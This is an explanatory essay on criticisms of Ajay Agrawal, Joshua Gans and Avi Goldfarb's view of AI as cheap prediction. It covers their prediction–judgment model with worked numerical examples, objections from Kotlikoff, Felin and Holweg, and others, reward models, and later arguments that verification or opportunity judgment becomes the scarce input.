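# Criticisms of Ajay Agrawal's view of AI as cheap prediction

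## What Agrawal and his coauthors argued about prediction and judgment

Ajay Agrawal is an economist at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management. Since 2018 he and two colleagues there, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, have argued that artificial intelligence matters economically because it lowers the cost of prediction. They define prediction as using information one has to generate information one lacks, which includes recognising a face or classifying a bank transaction as well as forecasting next month's sales. They also argue that cheaper prediction raises the value of human judgment, which is deciding how good or bad each outcome would be.

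Some critics say that "prediction" poorly describes systems that now write, reason and act. Others argue that models can learn the judgment that Agrawal and his coauthors reserve for people, or that the framing makes large and even catastrophic change look small. Agrawal and his coauthors have answered some of these criticisms and changed the framework. They divided judgment into two kinds in 2025, and they have shifted their focus from single tasks to redesigning whole organisations.

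Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb first presented the argument to a general audience in their business book *Prediction Machines: The Simple Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They had closely watched many young AI companies through the Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for start-ups. Agrawal founded the lab, Gans was its chief economist and Goldfarb was its chief data scientist, according to *When prediction gets cheap*, a review of the book in strategy+business. Agrawal has since edited *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026) with Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, which is about AI powerful enough to change the whole economy.

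### The three ideas of *Prediction Machines*

In a 2026 interview on the podcast Justified Posteriors, *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks*, Goldfarb summarised the book in three ideas. The first is that AI is a drop in the cost of prediction, in the statistical sense of filling in missing information. One of the book's examples is credit card fraud. In an extract printed by Outlook Business, the authors say the leading methods caught about 80 per cent of fraudulent transactions in the late 1990s and 98 to 99.9 per cent by the time of writing. Going from 98 to 99.9 per cent cuts the number of missed frauds by a factor of twenty, even though the change looks small.

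The second idea is that people find unexpected uses for whatever becomes cheap. In *The economics of artificial intelligence*, published in McKinsey Quarterly in 2018, Agrawal compared prediction to arithmetic, which semiconductors made cheap. Governments and armies first used it for calculations they were already doing. Later, engineers turned photography from a chemistry problem into an arithmetic problem. He expected prediction to find new uses in the same way and gave driving as an example. Engineers could never write enough rules to cover every situation on a city street, but they could train a machine to predict what a good human driver would do next.

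The third idea is that cheaper prediction changes the value of other inputs. Economists call two inputs complements if more of one raises the value of the other, and substitutes if more of one lowers it. Human prediction is a substitute for machine prediction, so its value falls, while data and judgment are complements and should become more valuable. Agrawal also counted the power to act as a complement. For example, one start-up at the Lab had built a very good forecaster of demand for yogurt, but it was worth nothing until a grocer used it to decide how much yogurt to buy.

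In the first years after publication, readers focused on the first and third ideas, and Goldfarb says he did too. Companies looked for their prediction problems and then asked what data and judgment those problems needed. Goldfarb told Justified Posteriors that the neglected second point "was maybe the biggest one". But the book bases its reassurance about human work on the third idea, the one the authors turned into a formal model.

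### Judgment as a separate step in a decision

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019), a chapter written for economists, bases its model on the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. A person chooses an action, x, without knowing the state of the world, θ. The payoff, u(x, θ), depends on both. A prediction is a signal about θ that sharpens the person's vague probabilities over the possible states. The person then picks the action with the highest expected payoff.

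Textbooks treat the function u as already known. In the chapter, Agrawal and his coauthors add the question of how anyone comes to know it. In their model, somebody has to work out what each action would be worth in each state, one pair at a time, and this takes time. They call that work judgment. Their term is much narrower than the everyday word, since it excludes wisdom, tact and estimating how likely an event is, which would be prediction.

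Their example is again credit card fraud. A bank must approve or refuse a transaction. If it knew whether the transaction was honest, the choice would be trivial. When it does not know, it also needs to know how much it loses by turning away an honest customer and how much it loses by letting a fraud through. If a machine puts the chance of fraud at 5 per cent, refusing is right only when missing a fraud costs the bank more than nineteen times as much as turning away an honest customer. A better fraud detector can make the 5 per cent estimate more accurate, but it cannot determine the ratio between those costs.

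Radiology shows the same split. A machine might give a mass in a patient's liver a 66.6 per cent chance of being benign, a 33.3 per cent chance of being malignant and a 0.1 per cent chance of not being real. Somebody must still decide how much a biopsy, or doing nothing, is worth in each of the three cases. Agrawal and colleagues left open whether that person would be a radiologist, a physician further down the line or a member of some new profession. So a rise in the value of judgment need not benefit the people who used to make the predictions. In a companion paper on jobs, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, likewise said that workers whose core skill is prediction, such as those who screen résumés, may lose, and that the net effect on employment is an empirical question.

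### A worked example

A numerical example makes the chapter's symbols easier to follow. Suppose there are two possible states and two actions. State 1 has a probability of 0.6 and state 2 a probability of 0.4. The safe action yields S = 7 in either state. The risky action yields R = 10 in some states and r = 0 in others. Before thinking about it, the person sees an even chance (v = 0.5), separately for each state, that the risky action would yield 10.

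Suppose first that judgment is free. Someone with neither prediction nor judgment sees a risky action worth 5 on average and chooses the safe action, worth 7. Prediction alone does not help, because the person knows which state is coming but not whether the risky action would turn out well in it, so the comparison is still 5 against 7.

Judgment alone helps. With probability 0.25, the person discovers that the risky action is good in both states and takes it for a payoff of 10. Otherwise, the gamble is worth at most 6, so the person plays safe and gets 7. The expected payoff is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 7 = 7.75. Someone with both prediction and judgment knows the state and what the risky action pays in it. That person gets 10 half the time and 7 the other half, for an average of 8.5. Prediction adds nothing by itself, but it adds 0.75 to the expected payoff of a person who already has judgment.

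In the model, though, judgment takes time. In each period of thinking, the person has a probability λ of working out the payoff in the state under study, and a payoff that arrives a period later is worth less by a discount factor δ. Agrawal and his coauthors combine the two into one number, λ̂ = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ), which is the share of a payoff's value that remains after the wait. It is higher when judgment is easier. If δ is 0.9 and the person has an even chance of success in each period, λ̂ is about 0.91. If the answer comes at once, λ̂ is 1.

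A person with a perfect prediction has only one state to think about. Thinking it through is worth 8.5λ̂, which exceeds the safe option's 7 when λ̂ is above about 0.82.

Without a prediction, the person first considers state 1, the likelier one, and takes the safe action if the risky one proves bad there. If the risky action proves good, the person can take it immediately, for an expected payoff of 8 (0.6 × 10, plus 0.4 × 5 for the state not yet examined). This plan is worth 7.5λ̂ overall and beats the safe action once λ̂ reaches about 0.93. Alternatively, the person can consider state 2 as well and take the risky action only if it is good there too. This second plan is safer but means waiting twice. It is worth 4.25λ̂² + 3.5λ̂ and becomes the best plan once λ̂ reaches about 0.94.

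| Ease of judgment (λ̂) | Best payoff without prediction | Best payoff with perfect prediction | Value of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 7.00 | 7.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.94 | 7.05 | 7.99 | 0.94 |
| 1.00 | 7.75 | 8.50 | 0.75 |

The last column rises until about 0.94 and then falls. Up to that point, easier judgment makes prediction more useful because the person can do more with it. Beyond it, the person without a prediction thinks through both states and so gains twice from any increase in the speed of thought, while the person with a prediction gains once. When thinking takes almost no time, preparing for every state is a fair substitute for knowing which one is coming.

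### The condition that drops out

Agrawal and colleagues proved the general result in Proposition 2, where e is the chance that the machine delivers a prediction. They showed that e and λ are complements when λ̂ is below a threshold and substitutes when it is above. The threshold is the point at which a person without a prediction would start thinking through the second state.

The relation also holds in the other direction, which is the one that matters for the claim about human work. In the example, raising λ̂ from 0.99 to 1.00 adds about 0.12 to the payoff of someone without a prediction but only 0.085 for someone with one. For a decision this easy to judge, cheap prediction lowers the return to better judgment.

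This condition is easy to miss, partly because Agrawal and his coauthors emphasised the opposite one. In the chapter's introduction and conclusion, they describe prediction and judgment as complements so long as judgment is not too difficult. That is also true, since at 0.80 in the table judgment is so slow that the person plays safe even with a perfect prediction. But the upper limit appears only in the proposition and the discussion around it. The economist Andrea Prat left it out of the reply printed with the chapter, *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"* (2019), summarising the result as complementarity "under reasonable assumption".

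The popular versions of the argument are unconditional. Agrawal and his coauthors wrote in the book that "the value of human judgment will increase because we'll need more of it", a passage that strategy+business quoted. In McKinsey Quarterly, Agrawal argued that the value of human judgment goes up as the value of human prediction falls.

The omission probably matters little for the sort of decision Agrawal and his coauthors had in mind. Even when judgment takes no effort, prediction in the example is still worth 0.75 to someone who judges and nothing to someone who does not; only the effect of a further improvement changes sign. They also gave a reason to think of prediction and judgment as "more naturally complements". Real decisions have many possible states, and the more there are, the less likely it is that one action is best in all of them. Without a prediction, a person falls back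 on a default that does tolerably well on average, so careful thought about each state has little use until a machine can identify which state applies.

Still, the result depends on judgment staying fairly costly, and Agrawal and his coauthors did not expect all of it to. In the part of the chapter on complex environments, they sketched a division of labour, which they labelled as speculation. Machines would handle common states, because somebody already knows the best action and a programmer can write it in. Machines would also handle states they cannot tell apart, by following a default. People would handle the cases in between, which are predictable but too infrequent for anyone to have settled the answer in advance. The authors added that watching people judge those cases might create opportunities to program that judgment too.

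### The two premises

The argument rests on two assumptions that the algebra does not establish, and most of the criticism concerns one or the other. The first is that recent AI is prediction. Agrawal and colleagues defined prediction as "the ability to take known information to generate new information" and argued that machine learning, the source of nearly all recent progress in AI, does this. They did not count the hand-written rules of the 1960s and 1970s as prediction technology. They also took no position on whether human intelligence is fundamentally prediction. Their claim was about the AI on sale, which then meant image recognition, fraud detection and early self-driving cars. They still held this view in *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2024).

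The second premise, which the chapter explicitly calls an assumption, is that machines do not judge. Agrawal and his coauthors write that working out payoffs "requires human understanding of the situation: it is not a prediction problem". Their stated reason was practical. Beyond some rudimentary experiments in closed settings, they saw "no current way for an AI to impute a utility function" that belongs to people. A footnote adds that, to the extent that the results bear on the comparative advantage of humans, "we assume that only humans can do judgment".

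The economists had earlier treated the claim that only humans provide judgment as an assumption about the technology of the day, but their book presents it as a fact about machines: "Prediction machines don't provide judgment. Only humans do" (Goodreads, *Prediction Machines Quotes*). In the book's example, knowing the chance of rain doesn't help people who don't know how much they like staying dry or hate carrying an umbrella. Agrawal was still defending the claim seven years later, when he told an interviewer in Euchner and Agrawal (2025), *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs.

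## Does "prediction" describe AI that writes, reasons and acts?

In 2018, the usual examples of AI were fraud detectors and image classifiers, so the claim that recent AI is prediction was easier to accept than it is for systems that write software and prove theorems. The economist Laurence Kotlikoff complained that Agrawal and his coauthors never defined AI. The strategy scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg accepted that AI predicts, but argued that the most important decisions need another kind of thinking. A simpler objection is that someone who asks for an essay or a working program is not asking for a forecast.

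### Kotlikoff on scanners and stored routes

In *Does Prediction Machines Predict Our AI Future?*, a review of *Prediction Machines*, Kotlikoff (2019) questioned the book's statement that "The current generation of AI provides tools for prediction and little else." He thought it risky to say what the current generation of something does without first defining it. His own very broad definition covered any tools that calculate, store and retrieve earlier calculations, and use them to guide machines and people.

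Much of what falls under that definition involves no prediction. Early satellite navigation stored the possible routes between two points and looked up the shortest. Later versions added congestion forecasts, which Kotlikoff considered less fundamental than the stored routes. He also cited shop scanners that would record purchases exactly, without using probabilities, as customers walked out. Another example was mobile payment in Chinese cities, which lets the tax authorities see what street vendors earn. He expected digital payments to matter far more to the world economy than driverless vehicles.

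These examples show that digital technology can change an economy without predicting anything, but Agrawal and his coauthors had no need to deny that. A stored list of routes belongs with the hand-written rules that their 2019 chapter left out. Kotlikoff's definition would count a spreadsheet as AI, but he was right that the boundary between AI and other software matters. Without one, nobody can test the claim that AI is prediction, because its defenders can dismiss any counterexample as not AI. A company that looks only for prediction problems may also overlook a more ordinary tool that would save it more money. Kotlikoff allowed that Agrawal and his coauthors "may very well be right" about new work in AI.

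### Heavier-than-air flight

Felin and Holweg (2024) raised a more basic objection in *Theory Is All You Need*. They argued that a system that learns from data holds each belief only as strongly as the existing evidence supports it. People sometimes believe things that go beyond the evidence or against it, which Felin and Holweg call a "data–belief asymmetry". They think new knowledge often starts this way, because the belief leads someone to form a causal theory and then run experiments that produce the missing data.

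Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and concluded that people would never fly. Lord Kelvin thought the same. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died attempting to fly in 1896, and Samuel Langley's machine failed nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903. Anyone forecasting from the record of past attempts would have put the chance of success close to zero.

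Wilbur Wright nevertheless described himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". He and his brother divided the task into lift, propulsion and steering. LeConte had looked at how much birds weighed, but the Wrights studied how birds held their wings when they turned. To solve the problem of lift, they built a wind tunnel and tested wings of different shapes and angles, which gave them measurements that no existing data contained.

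Felin and Holweg admit that they chose a convenient case, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is ahead of its time or deluded. The Wrights also used a great deal of past data. They asked the Smithsonian for records of earlier attempts at flight and studied them closely. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School said in *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a published debate among strategy scholars, that the brothers drew on 30 years of earlier research and failure.

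People could also work on flight without thinking it likely. A person who gives it a 1 per cent chance can sensibly pay for experiments if success would be worth more than a hundred times what they cost. Felin and Holweg measure the strength of a belief by a person's willingness to act on it, which blurs the difference between thinking something will work and thinking it is worth trying. In Agrawal's framework, a pessimistic prediction can justify the same wind tunnel if the payoff is very large.

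### What Felin and Holweg dispute in Agrawal's work

Felin and Holweg agree with *Prediction Machines* that AI is a prediction technology, and their own argument depends on that description. They object to the book's statement that "prediction is at the heart of making decisions under uncertainty". They summarise the book's view as a chain from data to information to prediction to decision, which they accept for routine decisions. But they think past data is a poor guide to rare and important ones, such as a company's choice of strategy. They add that firms using the same prediction tools will tend to reach the same conclusions, so none will gain an advantage.

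The chain leaves out judgment, which Agrawal and his coauthors place between prediction and decision, so part of the criticism does not apply to their view. The rest still applies because the person in the 2019 model starts with a fixed list of actions, and nobody thinks of a new one. Thinking of new actions is the step Felin and Holweg care about most. Agrawal and his coauthors' later idea of opportunity judgment, which means recognising where a process could be started or improved, comes closer to this step.

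Predicting something is also different from knowing what would change it. Csaszar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in an introductory essay also titled *Can AI Do Strategy?*, use the example of a shop whose customers often buy toothpaste and dental floss together. A purchase of toothpaste then predicts a purchase of floss, but that does not mean moving the two products next to each other would sell more of either. To find out, the shop has to move them or have a good theory of why people buy floss.

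The best evidence for the objection comes from venture capital. Felin cites a 2025 study by Bonelli of investors who adopted machine learning to help them choose start-ups. These investors moved towards companies that resembled past successes and became less likely to back the unusual ones that became rare, very large successes. They were using the kind of predictive tools that *Prediction Machines* is about. The study is less relevant to language models, because developers no longer train those only to match past data.

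### How developers train a language model

In the first stage of training, developers break a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Felin and Holweg put the training data of the largest models in early 2024 at about 13 trillion tokens. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and uses a mechanism called attention to account for the tokens around it. It then assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the model to make that token more probable. The penalty is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so a probability of 50 per cent gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 90 per cent gives 0.11.

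"Prediction" is the right word for this stage because the model guesses a hidden token that somebody wrote, and its guess can be more or less accurate.

Later in training, the model writes complete answers instead of guessing hidden text. Developers score each answer using either people's preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

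Training a model to write working code can make it worse at predicting what programmers write. Suppose that 70 per cent of programmers given a certain task write a version with a bug and 30 per cent write one that works. A perfect predictor of programmers would give the two versions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If it wrote code by drawing from those probabilities, its program would work 30 per cent of the time. Now suppose that developers reward it for working code until it writes the working version 99 per cent of the time. Its average penalty as a predictor of what programmers write rises from 0.61 to 3.23.

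In practice the first stage still limits the second. Jessica Hullman, another participant in the debate that Chatterji and colleagues published, notes that developers do not design the common reward methods to take a model very far from its original training data, because its behaviour tends to become less stable when they do. She adds that this training needs a good standard for what counts as correct, and that nobody knows what that standard should be for large, innovative business decisions.

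The ordinary meaning of "prediction" stops fitting once a model is trained on rewards, because the model's probabilities then determine what it does and no longer estimate what a person would have written. A defender could say that the model now predicts which answer would score well, and that does satisfy Agrawal's broad definition.

### The authors' reply and Goldfarb's concessions

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb titled their 2024 Harvard Business Review article "Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine". Agrawal explained the reasoning in a May 2024 interview for the Technology Policy Institute's *The Economics of AI*. He said that one of the main innovations in AI was to treat problems as prediction that nobody used to see that way. For example, people learn to translate at school through rules and exceptions, but engineers gave machines thousands of documents that professionals had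 already translated, and the machine predicts what a new English sentence would look like in Spanish. Engineers came to treat vision and driving as prediction too. He called ChatGPT a "next-best-word predictor" and said that the word "prediction" reminds people that "there's no ghost in the machine".

This is a reasonable answer to the objection about the product. Customers buy a translation, and the machine uses prediction to make it, just as people buy a digital camera for the photographs, which it uses arithmetic to produce. But the description of ChatGPT covers only the first stage of training. It explains a model's fluent writing better than its ability to write code that works.

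Goldfarb has since conceded more, telling Justified Posteriors in 2026 that he had not anticipated how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems. The book did discuss machine translation, but many of its examples of disruption came from driving and radiology, where change has been slower than the authors expected. Agrawal, whose recollection differs a little, told the Technology Policy Institute that they had imagined generative uses in 2018 but had not expected them to arrive so soon.

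The error about timing does little harm to the theory, but Goldfarb's other concession matters more. The book told companies to begin by identifying their prediction problems, and he now says "that's not really how we think about using AI today". He still holds that the technology is computational statistics "under the hood". Both statements can be true, but then "prediction" describes how AI works and is no longer much help in finding uses for it.

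### Three test cases

Translation is the easiest case. Accuracy has a fairly clear meaning because a sentence can be compared with a version a professional translator could have written. The framework also gives a manager useful advice. Good translation needs examples from the right field, and errors do much more harm in a contract than on a menu, so the manager has to decide which documents a person should check.

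Software is a harder case. Suppose a company gives an AI agent a job that would take a programmer a day. The agent reads the existing code, writes a change, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. It still produces each line by choosing tokens from a probability distribution. But the test results did not exist until the agent ran the tests, so it is doing small experiments and learning from them. Rosco Hunter (2024) anticipated this in *A Review of "Theory Is All You Need"*, a reply to an early version of Felin and Holweg's paper. Hunter agreed that a model that could not act on the world could not discover anything new about it, but argued that an experiment is a sequence of actions, and that a model might learn to predict the next action as it learns to predict the next word.

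The accuracy of each prediction is also a poor guide to whether the agent will complete the job. If the work takes 200 steps, each with a 99 per cent chance of being right, and no mistake can be repaired, the agent succeeds about 13 per cent of the time. If it catches and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, it succeeds about 82 per cent of the time. It would be more useful for a manager to ask whether the tests would reveal a mistake, and how much damage the agent could do before anyone noticed, than to ask how accurate it is, as someone who thinks of it as a prediction machine will do.

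The third case comes from pure mathematics. Suppose mathematicians ask a model whether every object of some kind has a certain property, and it answers with a counterexample. A small example is the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. The claim holds from 0 to 39, so anyone predicting from those forty cases would expect it always to hold. But at n = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

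Finding the counterexample also counts as prediction under Agrawal's definition, because it supplies missing information. But a correct guess that the formula must fail somewhere would have been almost worthless. The achievement is finding the number 40 and showing that the formula fails there.

### New knowledge and the difficulty of checking it

Any new result that a model proves also counts against Felin and Holweg's argument. They wrote that language models could not generate new knowledge, "at least not beyond random flukes", and gave the example of an imaginary model trained on everything written by 1633. They said its output would follow the majority of those texts and contradict Galileo's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun. By the same reasoning, a model trained on texts that describe a mathematical question as open should repeat that description rather than solve the problem.

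Some of their supporting evidence is also out of date. In *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, Felin and Sako (2025) cited models that failed simple puzzles. Given that Alice has four brothers and one sister, many models counted only one sister for her brother, leaving out Alice herself. That was a fair criticism of models in 2024, but it is not a reason to doubt what models can do now. Felin and Holweg acknowledged in a footnote that future AI might reproduce the kinds of reasoning they thought unique to people. Their broader claim, that training on past data prevents a system from going beyond it, is wrong if a model can prove results that were not in its training data, and can do so too often for luck to explain.

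Mathematics suits AI unusually well, however, because a computer can check a proof without gathering any facts about the world. Felipe Csaszar, who argued against Felin in the 2026 debate, said the central issue was that a learning system needs a clear signal of success, which strategy mostly lacks. Csaszar, Lee and colleagues likewise expect AI to enter strategy first where people can measure its performance, even if other parts of strategy require the deepest reasoning.

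Protein design is an intermediate case. Suppose a model designs new proteins to attach to particular targets, and one design in nine works. Laboratory tests would have to identify the successes, much as the Wrights used a wind tunnel, because a proof checker could not. The work is worthwhile if a success is worth more than the cost of nine tests. The model proposes proteins that do not yet exist and the experiments supply new data, which is most of the process that Felin and Holweg reserve for people.

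Their argument is stronger where nobody can repeat the test. Felin and Sako describe the founders of Airbnb, who believed that strangers would stay in each other's homes if a website could create enough trust. Investors and hotel experts dismissed the idea. A founder in that position waits years for a single result, which also reflects luck and other events of those years. Success with proofs or proteins would not show that AI can choose well in such cases, and Bonelli's findings on investors are a reason for caution.

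### What the definition still tells an economist

Agrawal's definition of prediction covers an AI writing a sentence, a piece of software or a proof. It would also cover a human translator, programmer or mathematician doing the same work. This breadth changes the meaning of "prediction is getting cheap" without making it false. In 2018, the claim referred to a fairly small group of tasks that a manager could look for in a business. Applied to the AI of 2026, it means that nearly all mental work is getting cheap except deciding what is worth having.

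Economists can still use Agrawal's claim that AI is cheap prediction to forecast which things will lose value and which will gain it. But describing AI's work as prediction now does little to distinguish it from human work. That distinction depends almost entirely on the premise that judgment stays with humans.

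## Does human judgment stay scarce when models learn what people want?

People reveal their judgment whenever they make a decision. If a bank officer refuses a payment with a 6 per cent chance of fraud and approves one with a 4 per cent chance, the officer is acting as though a missed fraud costs the bank between about 16 and 24 times as much as turning away an honest customer. From a few hundred such decisions, a statistician could narrow that range and apply the officer's standards to payments the officer never saw.

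The objection to Agrawal's view generalises from cases like this. People's choices and ratings show how they judge, and a machine can use them to predict how somebody would judge a new case, which makes judgment another kind of prediction. Since Agrawal and his coauthors argue that prediction is getting cheap, human judgment should eventually lose its scarcity for the same reason that human prediction did.

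### Learning from human ratings

AI developers already do something similar. To train a language model on human preferences, they show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They then fit a second model, known as a reward model, that gives each answer a score. In the usual version, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends on the gap between the two scores:

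P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If a reward model gives answers A and B equal scores, it predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either. If A scores 1 point higher, the predicted chance that people prefer it is about 73 per cent, and if A scores 2 points higher, about 88 per cent. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit people's ratings as closely as possible. They can then use its scores in training, even for requests whose answers nobody has rated.

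In the notation of the 2019 chapter, the request is the state θ, the answer is the action x, and the reward model's score estimates the payoff u(x, θ). Agrawal and his coauthors assumed that only humans could supply the payoff function, but a reward model supplies a rough version of it.

The scores are rough partly because they measure how reliably people agree rather than how much is at stake. If 95 per cent of raters prefer the answer without a spelling mistake, and only 60 per cent prefer the one with safer medical advice, the spelling mistake produces the larger gap in scores. The bank officer's decisions were more informative because they involved known risks.

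### Prat's comment and Goldfarb's memory of it

In the comment printed with the 2019 chapter, Prat argued that judgment is a different kind of problem from prediction and "cannot be solved through the analysis of big data". His example was university admissions. An algorithm trained on past students can predict an applicant's grades, although it has grades only for people who were admitted and enrolled. But the university also wants inspiring, successful and ethical graduates who will add to its reputation and finances. Grades are probably related to that goal, but nobody knows how. Prat thought university leaders would need theory, and perhaps qualitative research, to find out.

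Goldfarb remembers the comment differently. In 2026 the hosts of Justified Posteriors asked him whether prediction would take over more and more of judgment. He said that Prat's note covered "that exact idea", which he summarised as "with enough data, you can learn to predict judgment", and that people would then move up to higher-level decisions. In the printed comment, Prat says the opposite. Goldfarb's summary is closer to a suggestion in the authors' own chapter that watching people handle unusual cases might make it possible to program those decisions too.

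Prat's example combines two questions. The first is whether students with high grades go on to help the university. Under Agrawal's definition this is a question of prediction, because the answer is an unknown fact, though it may take decades to check. The second is how much the university should value ethical graduates compared with rich ones, which is a question of judgment. An AI that copied past admissions decisions would reproduce the officers' answers to both questions, including their mistakes, so it might replace the officers without doing the job any better.

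Prat also pointed out that people respond to the algorithm. Applicants hire consultants to learn what a university rewards, and fraudsters change what they tell the bank. Data collected under the old rules can then be misleading, and no data exist on how people will behave under untried rules.

### When checking becomes the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) apply the objection to Agrawal's work in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They cite his 2025 paper with Gans and Goldfarb, which models AI as a "bicycle for the mind", with human judgment as the essential complement. Catalini and colleagues reply that AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, "increasingly internalize the very judgment capacities these models reserve for humans". They expect the scarce input to be verification, or checking that an agent did what was wanted.

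In their model, the cost to automate a task falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and experience and on how long the consequences take to appear. They call the difference between what agents can do and what people can afford to check the "measurability gap".

Suppose a lawyer charges $200 to review a contract. An AI can do the review for $2, but a lawyer has to check it for $50, so the total cost falls to $52. If the AI's price then drops to two cents, the total falls only to $50.02. The company can now save much more only by making the checks cheaper or skipping them. Catalini and colleagues expect many companies to skip them, because the savings are immediate and the errors may stay hidden for years.

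They sort work into four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Unaffordable to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The first popular AI products fit this picture. People can check a chat reply, an image or a few lines of code in seconds, so those uses spread early.

Catalini and colleagues also think the supply of good checkers may shrink. Junior staff learn by doing routine work that agents now do, and experts who write down what they know help train their own replacements. Their literature review cites Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That fall would be an early sign of a shortage of future experts, though it doesn't yet show one.

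Catalini and colleagues disagree with Agrawal less than they first appear to. A person cannot check that an agent did what was wanted without knowing what was wanted, so verification includes some judgment. They also leave people to settle conflicts between values. Their more distinctive claim is that checking will continue to depend on people's time. Mathematics is an exception, because software can check a formal proof. In other fields, they warn that an AI checking another AI may share its blind spots.

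### Four activities with different costs

Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, asks what would happen if checking became cheap too. Jev is a model that the company TypeSafe AI sells for making fast, inexpensive decisions inside other software, such as scoring a document or choosing which cases to pass to a person. Hill separates four activities that people often call judgment or confuse with it. In Prat's university, they would look like this:

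- Prediction estimates an applicant's future grades.
- Evaluation scores the application against a stated list of criteria.
- Organisational judgment decides whether those criteria capture what the university cares about, and what to conclude from the scores.
- Authorisation decides whether the grounds are good enough for somebody with the authority to make an offer.

Hill argues that the costs of these activities don't have to fall together. A machine may apply a list of criteria for almost nothing while people at the university still argue about what belongs on the list. Economists who disagree about whether judgment is becoming cheap or scarce may therefore be talking about different activities.

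Automated evaluation could even create more work for people. Suppose a company's staff check 10,000 of its 100,000 transactions by hand. A machine then checks all of them and refers the doubtful ones to staff. If it refers 5 per cent, the staff's caseload falls to 5,000, but if it refers 15 per cent, their caseload rises to 15,000. Hill offers this kind of rebound as a hypothesis and has no data on whether it happens.

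He does cite evidence that machine checks are less independent than they look. Kohli tested nine leading language models as judges on three sets of language problems and found that the nine together provided about as much information as two independent votes. The result supports the warning from Catalini and colleagues about shared blind spots, at least for the tasks Kohli tested.

### Goldfarb's replies and delegated judgment

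Goldfarb accepts that some judgment will become prediction, but on the podcast Justified Posteriors he gave several reasons why this may not replace people. There may never be enough data on some kinds of decisions. Tastes change, so old choices can mislead. Nobody observes what would have happened if a person had chosen differently, and much of what people want is implicit.

The problem of unseen alternatives is a weaker defence of human judgment, because people face it too. Andrey Fradkin, one of the hosts, made this point and Goldfarb agreed. Changing tastes are a problem for a machine only if they change faster than it can collect data on new choices.

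Implicit goals are a more serious obstacle. Goldfarb described a man who runs AI at a large healthcare organisation. Every week at least 20 people offer him a product, and he picks one or two. He knows which decisions his colleagues insist on controlling, who has the power to resist a change, and who would be very unhappy with one but unable to stop it. Little of this is likely to be in any database. Goldfarb accepted that an AI could learn it in principle but thought that was a long way off.

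His most basic reply is that if machines exist to help people, they will always need people to tell them what people want. Even if that is right, it does little to show that human judgment will stay scarce. People know best whether they like their own lunch, for example, but they aren't paid for knowing it. Judgment would support human incomes only if employers needed it and could not get it more cheaply from a model.

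Judgment can also stay human while very few people supply it. Goldfarb said that a company choosing an AI vendor is delegating to that vendor its understanding of what matters, and advised managers to decide which outcomes they want before a salesperson persuades them otherwise. He added that a few model builders could end up with extraordinary power "because AI scales their judgment". With a reward model, for example, the developer chooses the raters and writes their instructions once, and the resulting judgments can then affect millions of answers. The book predicted that "we'll need more" human judgment, but in this case more judgment is used without more people being needed to supply it.

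### Two kinds of judgment

In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) divided judgment into two skills. Payoff judgment, which they had written about since 2018, is knowing which action to take in a given situation. Opportunity judgment is spotting where to start or improve a process.

In the simplest version of their model, a worker improves a product in rounds. In each round, the worker spots a possible improvement with probability γ and gains a net benefit M from making it. The process ends the first time the worker spots nothing, so its expected value is γM / (1 − γ). Any tool that raises M is therefore worth more to workers who are better at spotting improvements. If a tool raises M from 2 to 3, for example, the expected value rises from 2 to 3 for a worker with γ = 0.5 and from 8 to 12 for a worker with γ = 0.8.

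Payoff judgment works differently because tools lead people to put in less effort. Suppose a useful result is worth 100 to an analyst. Without a tool, the analyst puts in effort costing 20 and has an 80 per cent chance of success. With the tool, the analyst puts in effort costing 5 and has a 75 per cent chance. If we hold those effort levels fixed, an analyst who always knows how to use a good result gains 10 from the tool, while one who knows only half the time gains 12.5. Both save 15 in effort, but the better judge loses more from the lower chance of success. Agrawal and colleagues therefore conclude that payoff judgment complements a tool only if the drop in effort does not lower the chance of success.

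With this, the authors give up the unconditional form of the 2018 claim, which was about payoff judgment. The concession is partly old, since they note that they outlined a similar possibility in 2019, and Proposition 2 of that chapter already had an upper limit. They still state the claim about opportunity judgment without conditions, but it depends on the assumption that the tool leaves γ unchanged. If the tool raised every worker's γ to 0.8, the weaker worker would gain 10 and the stronger one would still gain only 4.

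The paper comes closer to the objection when it discusses full automation. Agrawal and colleagues allow an automated system to have judgment, but someone has to specify that judgment in advance, and they assume it can never be better than the judgment of the person the system replaces. They call the shortfall a flexibility gap.

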